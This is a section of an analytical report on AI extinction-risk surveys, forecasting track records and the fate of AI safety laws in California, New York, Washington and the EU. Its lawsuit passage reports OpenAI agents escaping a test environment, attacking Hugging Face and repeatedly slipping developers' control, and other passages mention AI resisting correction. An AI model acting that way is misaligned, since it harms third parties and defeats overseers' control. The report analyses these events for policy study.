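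Surveys disagree on whether experts or the public see more risk in AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues found that 400 American voters rated AI's risks as both more likely and more damaging than 120 experts did. Those experts were 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 contacted. The Forecasting Research Institute found the reverse when it asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

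### Quoting one survey for opposite purposes

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. These answers are invented, but their median and mean match those of the 1,321 people who answered the question in the second row of the table above.

| Figure | Calculation | An accurate way to quote it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Midpoint of the two middle answers, 5 and 5 = 5% | "The typical researcher sees a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this" |
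| Tail | 4 of the 10 answers are 10% or higher = 40% | "Four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction" |
| Mean | 162 ÷ 10 = 16.2% | "On average, researchers put the risk at about one in six" |

An opponent of regulation would naturally cite the median, and a safety advocate the mean or the share of high answers. If the most worried researcher had answered 30 instead of 80, the mean would drop to 11.2 per cent and the other two figures would stay the same. The mean therefore depends heavily on a few extreme answers, which the median does not show. An official who wants to know whether fear of extinction is a fringe view needs the share of high answers, because the median would still be 5 per cent if nobody had answered above 6.

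*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a ban, reports that 38 per cent of respondents to the real survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That figure is accurate, and it is the lowest of the four available shares. The passage doesn't mention that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

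An opponent could quote that 68 per cent, along with the 55 per cent of those asked who attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They would probably leave out the 70 per cent who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

### Why experts disagree, and whether reading helps

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined why experts' estimates differ. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each participant then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

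One text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why AI might do what people ask for instead of what they want. Another came from Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline was a Wired article about AI misuse that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the choice of text made little difference.

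Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, and most already had opinions. In Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience, too, newcomers changed their answers more than self-described experts did.

Field also found that experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people will control, and tend to think that it will have no goals of its own and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The others expect advanced AI to act as an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other,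 but either figure can easily be quoted alone to support one side.

Experts in the "tool" cluster also knew less about the safety literature. Only 21 per cent of the sample knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal might resist correction. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting it.

That would be encouraging for advocates, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People may also read the literature because they are already worried. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who naturally know the vocabulary and worry about the risks. If ignorance were the main cause, the readings should also have had a larger effect.

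### A scorecard of dated predictions

Experts' past predictions can show whether the beliefs they report in surveys deserve weight. The claims below are among the best known on each side, so they are a poor sample of everything either side has said.

| Claim | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: the full GPT-2 could be dangerous to release | OpenAI released it that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse | Wrong about that model |
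| Pause letter, March 2023: AI beyond GPT-4 might bring propaganda, mass automation and loss of control | Nobody paused; no catastrophe followed | Not scorable, since it gave no dates |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: superintelligence arrives in 2027 | The year has not begun | Not due; the lead author now thinks it unlikely |
| Gary Marcus, November 2024: language models have reached diminishing returns | Very large gains on hard tests | Wrong about AI progress |
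| Sriram Krishnan, August 2025: "imminent AGI" is "effectively proven wrong" | Very large gains; no agreed test of AGI | Premature |

GPT-2 was the first language model that a leading company held back for fear of misuse. OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, not extinction, and released larger versions in stages. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time, so the episode is part of their record too. The general worry was sound, since propagandists did later use much stronger models, but GPT-2 was too weak to justify it.

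The pause letter is harder to judge because its signatories mostly asked questions. It can't count as a success or a failure, since later events fit either reading. Readers could credit the signatories with foresight because AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, or object that three years of stronger models have not brought mass unemployment.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the opposite problem of seeming more precise than their forecasts were. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. By January 2026 their ranges for superintelligence had become very wide. A comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives Kokotajlo's range as 2027 to 2195, with a 10 per cent chance of an earlier date and a 10 per cent chance of a later one.

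Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was less cautious. In August 2025 he told The Atlantic, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over" (Wong, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). The two years end in August 2027, but the word "could" leaves room for dispute about whether the prediction was right.

Sceptics made their boldest claims when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) called the model an incremental update. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport found it slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. These were fair descriptions of GPT-5, but it was a mistake to infer from one product that the whole field was stalling.

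Two tests show how quickly that inference failed. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract visual puzzles designed to be manageable for people but hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025 (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best score was 2.5 per cent in October 2025 (Mazeika et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

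Marcus could defend the narrower claim that making language models bigger would not be enough by itself, since companies also changed how they trained the models. But a legislator who had postponed a decision because of the broad claim would have been badly misled.

AI researchers as a group erred in the same direction. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

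### What capability gains prove

These results refute capability sceptics who said that progress had stopped. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a benchmark doesn't measure how fast society adopts AI.

They do not show that catastrophe is likely, either. The advocates' argument also requires that developers lose control of very capable systems, and a puzzle score is no evidence about whether they will.

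The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give a rough idea of how much capability should affect estimates of risk. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who shared those views and considered the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall chance at 6 per cent. If the results of 2026 fully convinced them that progress was rapid, their estimate would rise to 10 per cent. That is a large increase in a terrible risk, but it still leaves a 90 per cent chance that no such catastrophe happens.

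### Did wrong predictions cost anyone their standing?

After GPT-5's release, safety advocates seemed to be losing the argument in Washington, though most had made no forecast about that model. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from a report for MIT Technology Review, describes them as on the defensive. White House advisers Sacks and Krishnan took one disappointing release as proof that the warnings were wrong. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* found that critics like Marcus now seemed "increasingly moderate".

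The advocates hardly changed their minds. The reporter interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety, and most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Russell denied that the case had ever depended on AI being imminent.

He is right about the logic, since a danger 20 years away can justify preparation now. But some advocates used imminence to get attention, and they can't expect listeners to forget the dates once they become inconvenient. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had a better reply in the same report. She noted that experts used to think human-level AI was many decades away, and now mostly expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20. That change is much larger than a delay of a year or two.

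The mood changed again with the 2026 models. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ten months earlier, advisers in the same administration had dismissed talk of imminent AGI. Officials evidently no longer regarded frontier models as a disappointment, though the order was an export control and doesn't show that they had come to fear extinction.

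Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists had already treated Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. Many researchers had ridiculed OpenAI for making the same kind of decision about GPT-2. Audiences seem to judge such warnings largely by how impressive current models are, and much less by the company's record.

This evidence comes mostly from journalism about a small circle of officials and experts. Pew's measure of public concern hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026, so neither GPT-5 nor its successors visibly changed the public's general attitude. Sceptics who said AI progress had plateaued don't appear to have lost much credibility either, though nobody has measured this for sceptics or advocates. People may mostly remember the mistakes of the side they disagree with.

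### When a warning works

Engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated, but the repairs could equally explain why there were so few problems. However, countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the work was unnecessary.

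A warning about AI can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a government forces a company to fix a dangerous model before release, the public sees a law that cost money and a model that did no harm, which is what people who never believed the warning expected. Some of the institute's forecasters allowed for such responses in their estimates, predicting that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

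Advocates can use this defence only when somebody acted on the warning and the action could plausibly have prevented the harm. Nobody paused after March 2023, so the signatories can't say that a pause prevented the harm they warned about. OpenAI did delay the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but it saw little misuse after releasing it. This suggests that the danger had been small all along, unless the delay gave others enough time to prepare.

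Warnings about unlikely events are also hard to judge by their outcomes. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent, nine times out of ten there will be no disaster, and the forecaster will look alarmist and less wise than a rival who called it impossible. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to revise that judgement.

### Making claims that someone can check

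Forecasters can avoid some of this by naming an event, a date and a probability, and by deciding in advance what will count. For example, the panel's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's *initial public release* on safety grounds by 2030. The American order of June 2026 didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the forecast had been that "governments will crack down on AI", both sides could have claimed to be right.

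Once the outcome is known, a forecast can be given a Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. In 2025 the median expert on the same panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Navier–Stokes is one of those problems, so that forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A sceptic who had said 5 per cent would score (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. If 2040 had passed without a solution, the expert would have scored 0.36 and the sceptic 0.0025. A good score on one question could be luck, but scores on dozens of questions show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates or dismisses risks.

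Reports of forecasts also have to state accurately what the forecasters were asked. The institute once asked its panellists what share of their fellow panellists would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after readers objected.

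Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but advocates and sceptics could both forecast events that should come earlier if the advocates are right. In the 2023 survey, 61 per cent of those asked thought it unlikely that typical leading AI systems in 2028 would let users know the true reasons for their choices. It will soon be possible to check this. Because a warning may prevent the disaster it predicts, a forecaster can give two probabilities, one if governments adopt a particular rule and one if they don't. An advocate who has done this isn't discredited if the rule passes and the disaster doesn't happen.

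Careful forecasts attract less attention, which may be why campaigners and columnists make so few of them. The title "AI 2027" would have been closer to what Kokotajlo believed in January 2026 if it had given the range 2027 to 2195, but far fewer people would have read the scenario.

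## How risk arguments fared in California, New York, Washington and Brussels

California's legislature has passed two bills meant to prevent AI catastrophes, both written by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Wiener described the dangers in much the same way both times. The bills differed mainly in how much they required of the companies.

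### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to secure a model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan before training began. They could not have released the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" of a "critical harm". Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

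The definition of critical harm turned the advocates' fears into events that a court could recognise. It included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime. Because the definition does not mention extinction, a legislator could vote for the bill without expecting AI to cause it.

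If a violation caused injury or damage, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages.

### Scientists on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as "light touch" and said it would legally require what the largest companies had already promised to do.

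Eminent scientists also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it "will harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially small developers. She had an interest in the outcome, since she had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, but her argument about small developers should still be judged on its merits. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, sided with Li. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI, not the general technology.

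Most of the companies opposed the bill, including some that had earlier asked for regulation. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August that federal rules would be better than "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) that he would welcome a strong federal law but that getting one would be "an uphill fight". The California Chamber of Commerce also argued for a national approach in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), and insisted that it supported safe AI. These opponents said that the bill was the wrong way to deal with the dangers of AI, and few told legislators that AI could never be dangerous.

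Wiener made concessions in August. Under the amended bill, developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and the attorney general could seek penalties only after actual harm or if a threat was imminent, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The wiki article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The advocates had persuaded the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

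### Newsom's reasons

Newsom accepted the advocates' basic premise but objected to the bill's remedy. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public false confidence, because a small, specialised model might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of where people used it. He wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

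SB 53 addressed only the last of these objections. It still selects developers by the size of their training runs. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to this in 2025 and asked for a threshold that took account of a model's capabilities and uses, but Newsom signed the bill. Perhaps the objection to size had never mattered much to him, or mattered only for a law with heavy duties. A ban on releases keeps useful products off the market if it covers the wrong companies, while a disclosure rule only makes those companies publish some unnecessary documents.

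Newsom may also have had reasons he left out. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and any governor would listen to them. The bill's popularity didn't prevent the veto. One of its sponsors, Economic Security California Action, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that he had thrown away the country's best opportunity for such rules.

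### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted a group of experts to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and Fei-Fei Li, who had helped defeat SB 1047.

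Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it did not endorse any bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators, *SB 53* (2025), includes a long letter in which the bill's supporters match its provisions to the report's recommendations one by one.

The letter quotes the experts as finding "unclear but growing evidence" of risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Wiener's office refers only to "growing evidence" in the same document, which makes the experts sound more certain than they were.

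Li's role may have helped Wiener more than any new evidence. Opponents of SB 1047 could cite her against it, but anyone who called loss of control a fantasy in 2025 would have had to disagree with a report she had co-written. The report also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill after vetoing a similar one. But he had chosen the group's leaders himself, so he may have wanted a milder law from the start and appointed people likely to recommend it.

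### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Write, follow and publish it |
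| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, after the developer publishes a report |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of training computation, 30 per cent for a repeat, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
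| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's largest penalty is less than a day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. The law's supporters wrote that its demands were "minimal" compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. But a developer that ignores its own published safety plan now breaks the law.

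Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53 on its way through the legislature. Late amendments then narrowed which employees the law protects if they report a danger, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The bill also lost a provision that let the attorney general update which developers the law covers, according to the supporters' letter. In the final version, a state department can only recommend changes.

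The Senate's 37 to 0 vote for SB 53 in May 2025 is not directly comparable with its 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047 the year before. The Assembly added the part of SB 53 that resembled SB 1047, the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, only after the Senate's vote. It then passed the final text by 45 to 7 in September.

### Why the two bills cannot isolate the argument

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 cannot show why the bills fared differently, because almost everything that might have mattered changed in the same year.

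The biggest change was in the bill's content. SB 53 left out the bar on release, the audit and the new regulator, any of which could have been what Newsom refused to accept. The bill's backing also changed, and now included the experts' report. Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode sponsored both bills, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm as a sponsor. By September 2025, the bill had the support of 48 organisations. They included the Future of Life Institute and several other groups that worry about extinction, as well as Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and the state's main union federation.

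The Chamber of Commerce and OpenAI opposed both bills, while Anthropic moved from qualified approval to an endorsement. The federal government had also changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute as a reason to wait. A year later he faced a Trump administration hostile to such rules, and he said that the new law would protect Californians while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards" (MLex, *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor*, 2025).

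Wiener's side gave nearly the same warnings in 2024 and 2025, about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Both times they also called the bill common sense and said it built on promises the companies had already made. These arguments therefore can't explain why the effort failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2025. The warnings didn't prevent success in 2025, even though the Chamber of Progress told legislators that evasion of human control was a "highly abstract" risk.

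### The law's first serious test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

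The complaint's front page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. SB 53 might apply to that, but its penalty is limited to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, he could have sought damages and a share of the model's training cost if he could show that a breach of the developer's duties had caused the attack.

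*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined Anthropic, so the defence is not disinterested. The lawsuit against OpenAI also raises a difficulty for this view. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If that is true, a state with a disclosure law still could not find out what had happened in the case where it most needed to know.

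Bonta invokes both present negligence and future catastrophe, which advocates tend to discuss as rival messages. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack the foreseeable result of careless testing. A few pages later he quotes OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The charge of carelessness gives a judge someone to blame, and the employees' warning explains why the case is urgent.

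### New York's better comparison

New York is a clearer test than California because one governor considered two versions of the same bill within a few weeks. Assembly member Alex Bores, whom a super PAC later campaigned against, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like SB 1047, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

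Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's new law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate, after which legislative leaders won back some of what she wanted to remove. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in her approval memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

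She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. It borrows much of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and sets lower fines than the original. It does not bar risky releases or require an outside audit. It is still somewhat stronger than California's law, because it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as in SB 1047, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

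The sponsors, governor, season and warnings were the same for both versions of the bill. Only the content changed, and the governor signed the second version after threatening to veto the first. This is better evidence than the California pair that a governor's decision depended on what the law would make companies do. It isn't conclusive, since governors sometimes threaten vetoes they would never carry out.

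Hochul also used the bill to stand up to President Trump, which had little to do with catastrophe. Eight days before she signed it, he had issued an order against state AI laws. Route Fifty reported that she wrote on X that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" but that she did. For a Democratic governor, opposing Trump may have been as good a reason to sign as anything Hinton or Bengio had said.

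### Washington and the states' right to regulate

Opponents of regulation had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas championed a version that would have denied some broadband money to states that regulated AI.

People who agreed on little else opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties defended their states' powers. Musicians wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon attacked the moratorium as a gift to technology companies, and safety advocates opposed it because Congress had passed no rules on frontier AI to replace the states' laws.

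Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for children and artists. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The vote count exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted to delete the moratorium because it had already lost. The vote also does not show how much the safety advocates contributed. Blackburn spoke mainly about children, artists and conservatives, and the coalition might have won without anybody who worried about superintelligence. The episode does show that a very mixed coalition can block a law, because its members only have to agree to oppose it. A coalition trying to pass a law on frontier AI has to agree on what the law should say.

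Since then the Trump administration has tried to get the same result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps:

| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws, and cuts off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
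| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 1 July 2026 | Draft statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal rules |

None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 act addressed discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. While xAI and the Justice Department were suing the state over it, the legislature replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado's governor had doubts about the act from the beginning.

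Congress came closest to a bargain in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in return would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported objections from unions, consumer advocates and a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to preserve stricter state laws, and Democrats were about to take control of the House.

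The exceptions for children's safety in these proposals should worry safety advocates. The deal between Blackburn and Cruz made one, Trump's order asked for one in any future federal law, and Obernolte and Trahan's later bill contains one. But that bill would also have barred new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anton Leicht feared that a broad coalition would get its popular demands met and lose its rules on extinction risk. The exceptions suggest how that could happen, though Trahan's revision would prevent it.

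### Brussels regulates models, then delays other rules

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by use and placed strict duties on some, such as software for screening job applicants. A model with many different uses did not fit this scheme. The Future of Life Institute and other groups pointed this out before ChatGPT's release, and after it the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models.

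In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. They wanted to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

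Some of the safety advocates' vocabulary made it into the act. Its introductory recitals mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed a month before the deal. The shared wording is good evidence that the idea reached the negotiators, but weaker evidence that it led them to adopt the rules, because ChatGPT had already shown that a single model could end up inside thousands of products.

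The EU later postponed a different part of the act. According to the law firm Cooley, companies and member states had complained about the pace, and the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect in July 2026. The duties for AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys moved to August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

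So Brussels delayed the duties that present-harm critics care about most and went ahead with those closest to the safety advocates' concerns. California did the opposite in 2024, when Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known risks in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. The missing standards are a more direct explanation for the Brussels delay than distraction, and it is also easier to apply rules to a handful of model developers than to every employer and bank in Europe. Present-harm critics could still cite the delay as a case of distraction.

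### Which patterns recur

| Case | Argument for regulation | Main messengers | Opponents' argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Prevent weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before they happen | Wiener, Hinton, Bengio | It harms innovation; leave it to Washington | Passed, then vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | The same dangers, with an expert report | Wiener, the working group, Anthropic | The risks are vague and hypothetical | Signed, as a disclosure law |
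| RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Severe harms, and federal neglect | Bores, Gounardes, Hochul | It is too broad and unspecific | Signed after a rewrite |
| Senate moratorium vote, 2025 | Protect children, artists and states' powers | Blackburn, governors, child-safety groups | Fifty sets of rules slow innovation | Moratorium deleted, 99 to 1 |
| Preemption since December 2025 | A president cannot cancel state laws | Civil liberties groups, unions, Democrats | The country needs one light standard | No statute; Colorado retreats |
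| EU rules for models | Rules based on use miss general-purpose models | European Parliament, safety groups | They hurt European start-ups | Binding, and on schedule |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Protect people's rights at work, school and the bank | European Commission and Parliament | The standards are not ready | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |

Disclosure rules survived in California and New York, while compulsory audits, large penalties and bans on risky releases did not. Illinois has since passed a similar law. The approach appeals beyond the safety movement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point".

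But the three state successes are not independent. Hochul used California's text as her alternative to a veto, and Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois laws. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, those states might have copied that instead. Colorado is a more independent example. Its original act was about discrimination, which suggests that the move towards disclosure has little to do with catastrophe. The EU is an exception, with binding duties and serious fines, though it has not yet imposed one on a leading developer.

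Decision-makers also repeatedly accepted that AI could be dangerous but rejected the proposed rules. Newsom did so in 2024, and Hochul objected to vague drafting, not to the idea that AI could cause severe harm. Both states' final laws still refer to catastrophes. More evidence of danger would therefore not necessarily have helped the advocates in either state. They needed to answer the claim that their rules would drive companies away or duplicate a federal law.

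Other lessons rest on a single case each. A prominent opponent of one bill helped lay the groundwork for the next only in California, and the Senate vote was the only time a coalition of child-safety groups, governors and safety advocates defeated a proposal outright. Even the better-supported patterns come from well-known bills that reached a governor or a final vote. Supporters of bills that died in committee may have used the same arguments, but nobody has counted those bills.

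California may soon test risk arguments again. Around the start of December 2026, Bonta and a state senator proposed a law to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The law would go well beyond disclosure, and further than SB 1047. Advocates can now cite a real loss of control and a prosecutor who has investigated it, but they are again asking for the kind of rule that governors have refused to sign.

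## The September 2026 warnings from Anthropic staff and the response in Congress

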